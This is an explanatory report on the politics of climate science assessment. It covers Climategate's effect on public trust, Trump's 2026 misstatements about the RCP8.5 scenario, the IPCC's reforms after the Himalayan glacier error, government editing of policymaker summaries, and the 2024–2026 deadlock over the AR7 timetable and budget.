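Americans' belief in global warming did fall around this time. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared nationally representative surveys of 2,164 adults in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around the turn of 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and trust in scientists also declined.

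The emails can explain only part of this. Little more than a quarter of the second sample had heard of them, and about half of those said the story had reduced their trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. The surveys were also more than a year apart and sampled different people. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered other possible causes from the intervening period, including a severe recession, a new president and less news coverage of climate change. They concluded that the emails had a significant effect, but that Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

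Other research found a smaller effect on public opinion. The Stanford psychologist Jon Krosnick polled about 1,000 Americans by telephone in June 2010. Only 9 per cent both knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy, and overall trust had barely moved since 2008. In a 2014 paper, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith reported that internet searches for phrases associated with climate scepticism rose steeply after the leak, but they found no effect lasting more than a few months. Searches measure attention better than belief, so this does not rule out a longer-lasting change of mind in a small group.

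By late 2012, 78 per cent of Americans in an Associated Press poll believed temperatures were rising, according to Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012), with the largest increase among people who distrusted scientists. YouGov (2013) found that the British public trusted senior climate academics more than any other group to tell the truth about climate change. The wider public's confidence in climate science seems to have recovered quickly. The emails probably did more to confirm the views of people who already doubted the science, including some politicians with a say in climate policy.

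### The RCP8.5 claims of 2026

President Trump's attacks on the IPCC in 2026 did not rely on leaked material. On 16 May he wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. He meant those based on RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that climate modellers had used since 2011.

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, found the claim false in several respects. The IPCC had admitted nothing and did not own the scenario. An international group of modellers outside the IPCC designs these scenarios, and it published seven new ones in April 2026 as part of a regular update. The group consults the IPCC but gives its comments the same weight as anyone else's. RCP8.5 described a world without climate policy and was not a forecast. Its emissions were near the 90th percentile of such scenarios in the literature of the time.

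Trump exploited a real change in the update. The modellers now consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of this century. The new high scenario reaches about 3.3°C in 2100.

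Critics of RCP8.5 also had a good point, since some researchers had wrongly presented it as "business as usual". A 2017 paper had already called the scenario's assumed fivefold growth in coal use exceptionally unlikely. But Trump left out the update's bad news. Even the lowest new scenario now peaks at about 1.7°C, above the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal, and the world is heading for 2.5 to 3°C.

*Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* reports that when FactCheck.org asked the White House whether Trump had meant the IPCC, a spokeswoman replied that "rogue climate activists" were still wrong and the president was still right. On 23 November Trump went further, writing that climate science had been "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down by the UN IPCC". Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, found that this had not happened and that he was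 most likely distorting the same update again.

The false attribution spread even among Trump's critics. Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026) mocked the November post but reported that the IPCC had retired RCP8.5 in May.

The IPCC had issued a correction on 20 May, four days after the first post, saying that it does not run models or own the scenarios it assesses. It declined to discuss the new paper because commenting on individual studies could pre-empt its assessment. This caution protects the assessment but makes it harder to answer misleading claims quickly. The IPCC will not give its assessment of the new scenarios until AR7.

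## The rules the IPCC adopted after 2010

The leaked emails embarrassed individual scientists, but the IPCC itself had published the false claim about Himalayan glaciers that made headlines soon afterwards. The IPCC was slow to respond, and its chair also faced questions about his work for companies. Between 2010 and 2012, governments revised the IPCC's rules on errors, sources, conflicts of interest and management.

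### Two errors and an accusation

The glacier claim appeared in the chapter on Asia in the 2007 volume on impacts. The chapter said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that fast. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, not a peer-reviewed study.

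In the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a committee appointed by an organisation of national science academies used the IPCC's review records to trace how the claim had survived. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Two of the 12 expert comments on the second draft concerned the false passage:

- David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed a contradiction. One sentence had the glaciers disappearing by 2035, while the next had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text alone.
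- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, which seemed to be expanding, and suggested papers to consult. The authors replied that they could not get hold of them and would consider them for the final version.

The Indian government also objected to a similar statement in the draft summary. It called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it either supported with a reference or deleted. The authors cut back the summary but kept the claim in the chapter. The committee blamed the authors for neglecting the comments and the review editors for letting them do so.

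In November 2009, a paper for India's environment ministry disputed the rapid retreat of the glaciers, and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC issued its official statement on 20 January 2010, more than a month after the error had become widely known, but did not say whether there had been an error or whether a correction would follow. IPCC leaders blamed a vacant communications post and a breakdown in relations with the disbanded teams behind the 2007 report.

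The same volume said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26 per cent, and rivers could flood a further 29 per cent. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had given the IPCC the wrong wording. The Dutch government then asked the agency to check the report's findings on regional impacts. The agency concluded in 2010 that the key findings still stood, but that the summary emphasised negative impacts more than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to. The agency was not an ideal judge, because it was responsible for one of the errors, but the US National Research Council also upheld the IPCC's key findings.

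Pachauri advised banks and energy companies while chairing the IPCC. In December 2009 the Sunday Telegraph alleged that he had profited from such links. Pielke (2010), a political scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, asked in *NAS on COI* whether Pachauri would have a conflict of interest under the guidelines of the US National Academy of Sciences, which also cover the interests of a person's employer. Pielke thought the answer "pretty obvious".

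The accountancy firm KPMG examined Pachauri's finances. It found that the companies had paid their fees to TERI, the research institute he ran, and found no evidence that he had benefited personally. The newspaper apologised in August 2010. But TERI had commissioned the audit, and a chair may have a conflict of interest even when companies pay his institute rather than him. The InterAcademy Council did not investigate the allegations, which it considered outside its mandate.

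### The review by the science academies

In March 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC worked. The council appointed a committee of twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The committee had four months. It heard from Robert Watson and Ben Santer, and from critics including Pielke and John Christy, and it put a questionnaire online. More than 400 people contributed. Twelve outside experts reviewed the draft, and the council released the report on 30 August.

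The committee judged the IPCC's procedures, not its scientific conclusions, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) pointed out. Its funding came largely from UNEP, the WMO and seven governments, all of which had a stake in the result. But the academies chose the committee, and it criticized the IPCC frankly.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review found the assessment process "successful overall", but said that the IPCC's management structure had hardly changed since 1988, although the work had become much larger and more contested. Nobody had the authority to act for the IPCC between its annual meetings.

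The committee also criticised how authors expressed certainty. In the summary of the volume on impacts, they had attached "high confidence", meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, to statements with little evidence. Some statements were so vague that they were hard to refute.

Another weakness was the IPCC's handling of sources that were not peer-reviewed. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the 2001 volume on physical science, but only 59 per cent in the volume on impacts and 36 per cent in the one on cutting emissions. The committee did not want to ban other sources, such as government statistics and company reports, because some topics depend on them. IPCC rules already required authors to check these sources critically and label them in the reference list, but the committee found few labels in the 2007 reports.

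### What governments accepted

Governments discussed the recommendations in Busan in October 2010, where Pachauri called for a "government-driven" response, according to the IPCC (2010). They made most of the decisions in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and Kampala that November. In June 2012 the IPCC (2012) announced that the process was complete.

| Recommendation | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An executive committee with three independent members | A committee of elected IPCC leaders, with senior staff as advisers | Weakened |
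| An elected executive director to lead the secretariat | An appointed head, with largely the same duties as before | Declined |
| One term for the chair and co-chairs | One term, unless the Plenary lets someone stand again | Adopted, with an exception |
| A rigorous conflict-of-interest policy | A policy with mandatory disclosure, but no explicit duty to declare work for a government delegation | Adopted, but weakened in negotiation |
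| Quick approval of minor corrections by the executive committee | A detailed error procedure, run mainly by the working groups | Adopted in a different form |
| Labels on sources without peer review, and a list of unacceptable kinds | Priority for peer-reviewed work and more checks on quality, but no labels | Weakened |
| A common scale for uncertainty, with probabilities only for well-defined outcomes | Common guidance for all working groups | Largely adopted |
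| A communications strategy with rapid responses and rules on who may speak | Guidance in 2011 and a full strategy in 2012 | Adopted |

The independent members were meant to make the executive committee more credible. The UK, France and Slovenia supported the idea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010), but the United States, Australia, Brazil and others questioned it. Saudi Arabia and Russia were among those wary of creating a new body at all. The terms of reference agreed by the IPCC (2011) let the committee deal with urgent matters, communications and errors. The reviewers had also wanted it to be able to make modest changes to a report's scope as the science developed, but the terms do not mention this power.

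The proposal for an elected director failed because most governments thought the post did not fit UN practice. Their objection was reasonable, but because of it the IPCC did not gain a full-time senior scientist who could speak for it.

Governments dropped the rule that authors must label sources from outside journals, which authors had been ignoring. They had some good arguments. The United States said that some of these reports are reviewed as rigorously as journal papers, and Mali worried that authors already used too little of this material on developing countries. But readers lost an easy way to see which claims rested on work like the WWF report.

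The review process changed less than the glacier case might have justified. The InterAcademy Council wanted review editors to use their authority more fully, and governments agreed to give them better guidance. But the working group co-chairs, who are responsible for the report, still choose the editors. The council had pointed out this prevents a truly independent review, though it could not identify an outside body that could do the job.

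### Declaring interests

An IPCC task group designed a separate policy because it thought the rules that international organisations use for salaried staff would discourage volunteer scientists from taking part. The current version (IPCC, 2024) applies to Bureau members, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the technical support units. Secretariat staff follow the rules of the WMO or UNEP. The policy does not cover outside reviewers or government delegates.

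Under the IPCC's conflict of interest policy, a conflict is a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strongly held view counts as bias instead, and the IPCC is supposed to deal with it by choosing author teams with a range of perspectives. People must declare significant and relevant interests, such as jobs, consulting work, research funding, investments and patents, and report any changes every year.

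Who judges the form depends on the person's role:

- For Bureau members and candidates, a Conflict of Interest Committee decides. It consists of the elected members of the Executive Committee and two legal experts, from UNEP and the WMO. A candidate with a conflict that cannot be resolved may not stand for election.
- For authors, review editors and most support staff, the working group's Bureau decides before they start. Authors and review editors can ask the committee to review the decision.

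People can resolve a conflict of interest by selling the investment that causes it, for example, or by staying out of the discussions it affects. In exceptional cases, an author may continue despite an unresolved conflict if their contribution is unique and the committee thinks it can protect the report from the conflict. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author continue.

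Everything else stays confidential. The secretariat keeps the forms and records of decisions until five years after the assessment cycle, then destroys them. Confidentiality makes it easier for volunteers to be frank, but outsiders cannot check whether the committee was too lenient. Its elected members also judge their own colleagues, although nobody may take part in their own case. The original procedures of the IPCC (2011) allowed the committee to consult an expert advisory group, which the 2024 version no longer mentions.

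These rules would have required Pachauri to declare his advisory roles if they were significant and relevant, even though the fees went to his institute, but the public would not have seen his disclosure form.

### Correcting errors

The IPCC began work on an error procedure before the InterAcademy Council reported. Its Bureau IPCC (2010) discussed a protocol in May 2010. The version amended by the IPCC (2013) works as follows for an alleged error in a chapter:

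1. The secretariat logs the claim and sends it to the current co-chairs of the working group.
2. The co-chairs and the working group's Bureau decide whether to act. They can close the case at this stage only if they all agree that no action is needed.
3. Otherwise, they consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors. If the authors accept the error, they draft a correction for the Bureau to approve, with help from outside experts if necessary.
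4. If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has another two months to respond.
5. If the disagreement continues, the IPCC chair has two months to appoint at least three experts who had no leading role in either the old assessment or the current one. They have two months to report.
6. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error and says that the issue must wait for a later assessment.

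A disputed case can therefore take eight months even if everyone meets the deadlines, which is too slow to answer a news story. The procedure's advantage is that authors cannot simply suppress a complaint. The Plenary must also approve corrections to the Summary for Policymakers, though it may delegate this to the Executive Committee.

The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research or to argue for a different opinion. These limits still apply, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. Without them, opponents could reopen any finding they disliked by calling it an error.

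### How the rules have worked since

No error in the two full assessments since then has caused a scandal as large as the one over the glacier claim. The new rules may have helped, but authors had also recently seen how much damage one careless paragraph could do.

The IPCC now responds faster. In 2010 it took more than a month to issue an unclear statement. In 2026 it corrected President Trump's claim about the RCP8.5 scenario within four days, although he repeated the claim afterward. Under the IPCC's error procedure, updating a scenario to reflect later developments does not count as an error in an earlier report, which helps explain why Trump's charge was misplaced.

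In June 2011, a month after governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy, the blogger Steve McIntyre pointed out that a Greenpeace employee had been a lead author of the IPCC's new report on renewable energy. The employee's chapter discussed a scenario he had helped to write, and the IPCC's press release led with the scenario's most striking figure. The policy would not necessarily have kept him out, because it treats strong views as something to balance. The InterAcademy Council had suggested considering whether authors would be reviewing their own work, but the policy does not mention this. Conflicts of interest have since caused disputes at the UN AI Panel too.

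The term limit makes a repeat of Watson's defeat less likely, because a chair can seek a second term only if the Plenary agrees. It also gives most chairs less reason to please governments to win re-election. Hoesung Lee, the first chair elected under the rule, served one term. But governments still choose every new chair, so they can back a candidate they expect to be more cautious.

The reforms did little about pressure from member governments, which negotiated them. At the Abu Dhabi talks, some participants objected to a proposed rule that authors disclose any involvement in a government delegation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–13 May 2011* (2011). They argued that many countries have few climate experts and need the same people for both roles. Governments replaced the rule with a general reference to organisations interested in the report. The final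 policy says only that people "should avoid" approving text on a government's behalf if they helped to write it. It does not require delegates who wrote none of the report to declare anything, even if their governments depend on selling oil.

Governments also kept line-by-line approval of the summary. The InterAcademy Council had suggested approving it section by section, to save time and reduce the opportunity for political interference, but did not make this a formal recommendation. The Council thought governments' different political agendas might cancel each other out, and noted that authors could reject changes that contradicted their chapters. Neither safeguard protects decisions on the timetable or the budget, because authors have no say in them and the consensus rule lets a minority of governments block them.

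## Changing the text of the summary

Authors can reject false statements during line-by-line approval, so a government that dislikes a finding usually tries to get the sentence made vaguer or removed. The best documented case is the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, which governments approved in Berlin while negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement.

### From objection to agreed wording

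*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how delegates change the summary. The draft passage appears on a screen, and its authors sit on the podium beside the co-chair. Delegates object or propose new wording, and the authors say whether each proposal is consistent with the report's chapters. If the disagreement continues, the co-chair sends the passage to a contact group, a smaller meeting in which the governments concerned draft alternatives with the authors. Delegates sometimes phone a minister for instructions. The new text then returns to the full session, where any government can still object, even one that did not attend the contact group. If nobody finds acceptable wording before time runs out, the passage is deleted.

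One sentence in Berlin went through most of these steps. The draft said that burning fossil fuels had caused 80 per cent of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), Saudi Arabia wanted the sentence to cover 1970 to 2010 instead, and Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar, Iraq and others agreed. Saudi Arabia also wanted to delete the words "fossil fuels", and said the fossil fuel share would be lower over four decades. Germany, the UK, Sweden, Jamaica and Mexico wanted to keep the draft. IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri warned of headlines about a few countries getting the finding removed, and Belgium reminded delegates that they were writing "a summary for, not by, policymakers".

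An informal group settled the matter. The approved sentence says that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes contributed about 78 per cent of the increase in emissions from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010. The finding stayed in the summary. Saudi Arabia had predicted that using the longer period would lower the share, but it did not. The sentence is harder to follow, though, because it combines fossil fuels with industrial processes and mentions the most recent decade, the one most relevant to policymakers, only at the end.

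Other sentences changed in similar ways:

| Draft | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | China and Canada questioned its accuracy; Saudi Arabia and India wanted a longer period | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | China questioned the "high confidence" label | "About half", still with high confidence but without the tonnages |
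| Scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C need emission cuts of 40 to 70 per cent by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | Numbers kept, with the cuts needed for less ambitious scenarios added |

Governments did not manage to hide the recent acceleration in emissions, because they also approved a sentence stating that emissions grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, compared with 1.3 per cent a year over the previous three decades.

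### The country groups removed in 2014

The draft also sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how emissions had changed in each. The grouping was sensitive because the Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries, and governments were deciding whether to keep that division. Emissions in industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing fast.

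A contact group argued about the grouping for three days. The authors said that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Opponents replied that World Bank categories had nothing to do with climate change, and that sorting countries by their income at one point in time gave biased results. They also said that income did not "capture history", meaning the emissions rich countries had built up over time. They expected the summary to be used in the treaty talks, where it could shift responsibility onto them.

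Some suggested grouping countries as developed and developing, or into five regions. The authors objected that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section except in a footnote on methods, but several countries still refused.

The record of who objected is incomplete, because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on contact groups. It describes the objectors as developing countries in the high- and middle-income groups. In the full session afterwards, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed keeping even the references to the chapters behind the deleted text. Saudi Arabia also raised formal reservations about grouping countries by income or emissions per person, according to the IPCC's report of the session.

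The summary lost:

- a figure showing carbon dioxide emissions by region
- a figure showing emission trends in each income group
- a figure comparing the carbon dioxide each income group emitted on its own territory with the emissions caused by what it consumed
- part of a fourth figure, showing total emissions by income group
- two paragraphs and part of a third, on how emissions differed between sectors, regions and income groups
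- two references to the relevant chapters.

Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico joined the United States, the UK and the EU in expressing concern about the deletions, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

The approved summary still says that economic and population growth were the main drivers of rising carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, and that the contribution of economic growth had risen sharply. But it no longer shows which groups of countries the growth was happening in. Germany also tried to restore a sentence from an earlier draft saying that ten countries accounted for about 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but governments could not agree on that either.

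The objectors had a point, since any way of grouping countries makes some look more responsible than others. But they ended up with no grouping instead of a fairer one. Even the regional figure was removed, although some objectors had suggested regions as an alternative.

Developed countries had their own objections to the draft. Hughes quotes a written comment, submitted before the session, that called a statement about developed countries' responsibility for climate change "biased and factually incorrect". The comment argued that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all emissions since 1850. Most of the published comments are anonymous, so Hughes had to infer from their content which side they came from.

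### What the authors wrote afterwards

The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, a coordinating lead author, complained publicly within days. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes him as saying that governments sometimes insisted on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". The text on international cooperation, which Stavins had worked on, shrank from 677 words in the draft sent to governments to 233 in the approved version.

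In July 2014 the journal Science published three articles by people who had worked on the report. They disagreed about how much harm the deletions had done:

- David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi presented the analysis of country groups that governments had cut. They complained that "a small number of countries can block findings" on which a large number of scientists agreed after years of work and review.
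- Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Jan Minx, who headed its technical support unit, said that the approved summary was still "scientifically credible" because the authors had kept it consistent with the full report.
- Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes the IPCC's work from ordinary technical reports.

Edenhofer was not entirely satisfied either. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he regretted that governments had not agreed on more of the material evaluating past climate policies. He warned that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to present such material in approved summaries.

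Victor also stressed that the deleted material was still in the full report. The evidence was therefore public, but governments had removed it from the document their ministers were most likely to read.

### What comparisons of drafts and summaries show

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts sent to governments with the approved text for all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent. For six of them, the number of words deleted was at most 17 per cent of the number added. The proportion was higher for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, approved in Berlin (33 per cent), and the 2007 summary on impacts (47 per cent). Both approval sessions were especially tense, and both summaries lost figures.

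The researchers also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made about two-thirds of these before the session, in response to written comments from governments. Those changes were most often meant to improve clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. Changes during the session were more likely to make the text relevant to policy, add examples or adjust the emphasis.

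The text on politically sensitive findings often grew longer instead of being removed. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. The findings it describes are the basis of the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before passing a given temperature. *Changing climate change*, a study of that concept, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the material and that it was reportedly the last part governments approved. The IPCC authors had seen critical review comments and prepared for resistance.

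Mach and colleagues relied on their own knowledge of the session to judge why people had made each change, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group on impacts. Word counts also cannot show whether a text has become weaker. When governments approved the next summary on cutting emissions in 2022, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions, according to Hughes. The word limits a sentence to emissions that nobody captures, so adding it makes the text longer but weaker. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its findings harder to communicate.

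A draft of another summary from the same assessment cycle described solar and wind electricity as "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* reports that, after Saudi objections, the sentence was changed to say that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. The new sentence is still accurate but no longer mentions solar, wind or fossil fuels.

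*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. It found that the summaries for policymakers emphasise the more severe end of the ranges given in the longer technical summaries, though they stay within those ranges. This complicates the idea that approved summaries are too mild, but the effect is modest. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* puts it at 4 to 13 per cent of the maximum possible on the study's scale, depending on the assessment.

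The study compares two finished documents, so it cannot separate the authors' choices from changes made during approval. Governments may have made the summaries more severe, or they may have softened drafts that were even more severe. The study measures how alarming the stated findings are, so it would not detect the removal of figures showing which countries emit most.

### The arguments for and against approval

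Critics object that approval gives a few governments too much influence over what the public reads. About 100 governments attend a typical session, but Hughes estimates that only about 30 take an active part. In the sessions for the three main volumes of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. Many countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once.

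Approval can also delay a report. The 2022 session of the working group on cutting emissions ran two days over and was the longest in the IPCC's history. In the 1990s the same working group needed an extra session because developing countries would not accept its draft, which cited economists' estimates that put a lower value on human life in poorer countries. Governments changed the text, and some authors then dissociated themselves from the summary.

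Supporters reply that governments may question the wording and the choice of findings, but may not "alter scientific facts", as Space Daily (2014) put it in a report on the Berlin dispute. This rule helps keep false statements out of the summary, but it doesn't stop governments from blocking accurate ones. In Berlin, the authors could reject a misleading sentence about income groups, but they had no way to make governments accept an accurate alternative.

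Authors and co-chairs have some ways to pressure a government that objects. At the 1995 session in Madrid, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban told Ben Santer that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia nevertheless withdrew its objection to one sentence rather than be the only country named in a footnote.

Approval can also improve the text. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them. *Governmental Approval* notes that the process also gives governments a sense of ownership. This makes the summary harder for them to disown, as Bert Bolin had hoped when he argued for involving them.

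### When governments withhold their support

The 1.5°C report showed the limits of that ownership. IPCC members approved its summary in October 2018. At the UN climate conference in Poland that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Hughes explains in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* that they worried their approval of the report would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which avoided any judgement on its content. The four governments could not change the approved text, but they weakened its status in the negotiations.

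A government can also put its disagreement on record and let the report go ahead. This happened in 2008 with the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), a global review of farming research directed by Robert Watson, the former IPCC chair. Nearly 60 governments approved the executive summary of its synthesis report. The United States, Canada and Australia, all major agricultural exporters, did not fully approve it, and the published report includes both the full summary and their reservations. The United States said it had substantive concerns about each of the assessment's reports, while Australia said it could not agree with every assertion and option.

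In 2025 governments failed to agree on any summary for the seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7), UNEP's flagship assessment. Watson co-chaired the assessment, and 287 scientists from 82 countries worked on it. UNEP's rules require consensus on the summary. At a five-day meeting in October, the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes seen by the news agency AFP and reported in the Taipei Times (2025). e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, citing the New York Times, also names Russia and Iran among the countries that opposed the conclusions.

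Watson told the BBC that the United States skipped the meeting in Nairobi and joined by teleconference only "at the very end", to say it could not agree with most of the report. In his account, quoted in Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*, the American objections covered climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. The scientists refused to change their findings.

UNEP published the full report that December with an executive summary, but without the usual government-approved summary. Its head, Inger Andersen, called the outcome "regrettable" but said the report's integrity was not in question. The scientists had kept their findings intact but had not won government endorsement. The dispute continued at the UN Environment Assembly that month. Ministers welcomed the launch of GEO-7 in their declaration, but delegates could not agree on how to mention it in the decision on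 UNEP's medium-term strategy and left it out, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

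## Holding up the timetable and the budget

A government that cannot change a report's text can still try to delay the report until it is too late to matter. At six meetings between January 2024 and October 2026, governments failed to agree on when the three main volumes of AR7 should be published. By the end of 2026, the dispute had nearly stopped the IPCC from spending its money.

### Why 2028 matters

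The first global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review, ended in 2023 and informed national climate targets for 2035. The second ends in November 2028, at the COP33 climate summit. According to Carbon Brief, countries began collecting information for it in November 2026, a technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and governments then negotiate the conclusions.

IPCC scientists played a direct part in the first stocktake. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, recalled co-chairs and authors "pushing back on arguments" from governments in the workshops. He said they established that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. The finding on cost came from the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions, and some governments now want the next edition published in 2029. That would be too late for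 the 2028 stocktake, and the following one is five years later.

Governments could still use other research, including UNEP's annual reports and the IPCC's own special report on cities, due in 2027. But they have not approved most of this research line by line, so they can dismiss it more easily. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, thinks publishing in 2028 would put countries under "much higher pressure" to agree on ambitious conclusions. He warns that it would not change their basic interests, and that even 2028 is "already kind of late" for a proper discussion of the findings.

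### Six meetings without a date

In earlier cycles, governments took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable. They have still not settled the one for AR7, which began in July 2023.

Changemakr's *Governments fail to agree timeline for climate science reports* quotes an Earth Negotiations Bulletin summary saying that the January 2024 talks in Istanbul "teetered on the brink of failure". Governments set a date only for the Synthesis Report, which will appear in 2029, after the stocktake. In Sofia later that year, the working group co-chairs unsuccessfully proposed finishing all three main volumes between May and August 2028. The Hangzhou meeting in early 2025 overran by more than 30 hours. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries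 had to leave before the others took the final decisions. Those who remained let the work continue without a deadline.

In Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs offered longer review periods and postponed the last two approval sessions to July and September 2028. Grenada called this "a compromise of a compromise". Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports that a majority wanted to align the reports with the stocktake, while a "smaller, but growing" group wanted more time. When a co-chair produced a chart of the new schedule at some delegates' request, other governments objected to the overlapping reviews it showed. The timetable was not on the original agenda in Bangkok in March 2026. Governments added an item on the reports' progress but could not agree even on how to resolve the dispute.

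For the Addis Ababa meeting in October 2026, IPCC chair Jim Skea prepared a paper with three options. Governments expanded these to seven and then cut them to four, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for Third World Network, a group of NGO observers.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Volumes finished before COP33 |
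|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

Option 1 was the Lima compromise, and option 3 came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. The options' dates for the physical science volume differ by at most a month, so the dispute is over the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions. None of the four options would deliver all three volumes before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a schedule that would have met that deadline, with approvals from February to April 2028, but it did not make the final list.

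The meeting overran again, and many delegations from the poorest countries and small islands had to leave. Skea then suspended it, Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*. In November the dispute became one of the main issues at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey, where several countries wanted the summit's political statement to mention it.

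### How the dispute reached the budget

Until 2026, governments could approve the IPCC's activities one year at a time, because the early steps were the same under every proposed timetable. Skea had called this the "worst option", but it kept the authors working. From 2027, the proposed timetables put author meetings and reviews on different dates, so a budget that pays for a particular meeting that year can favour one timetable over another. Some governments objected to budget proposals for that reason. The Addis Ababa meeting ended with no agreed budget for 2027 or later.

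The IPCC was already short of money, partly because US contributions had stopped. The WMO had also asked it to pay 300,000 Swiss francs for administrative support that had previously been free, and governments at the Lima meeting put off a decision. The trust fund still had money at the end of 2026, but the immediate danger was a lack of permission to spend it. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter from that November in which scientists working on the new reports warned about the funding and the timetable.

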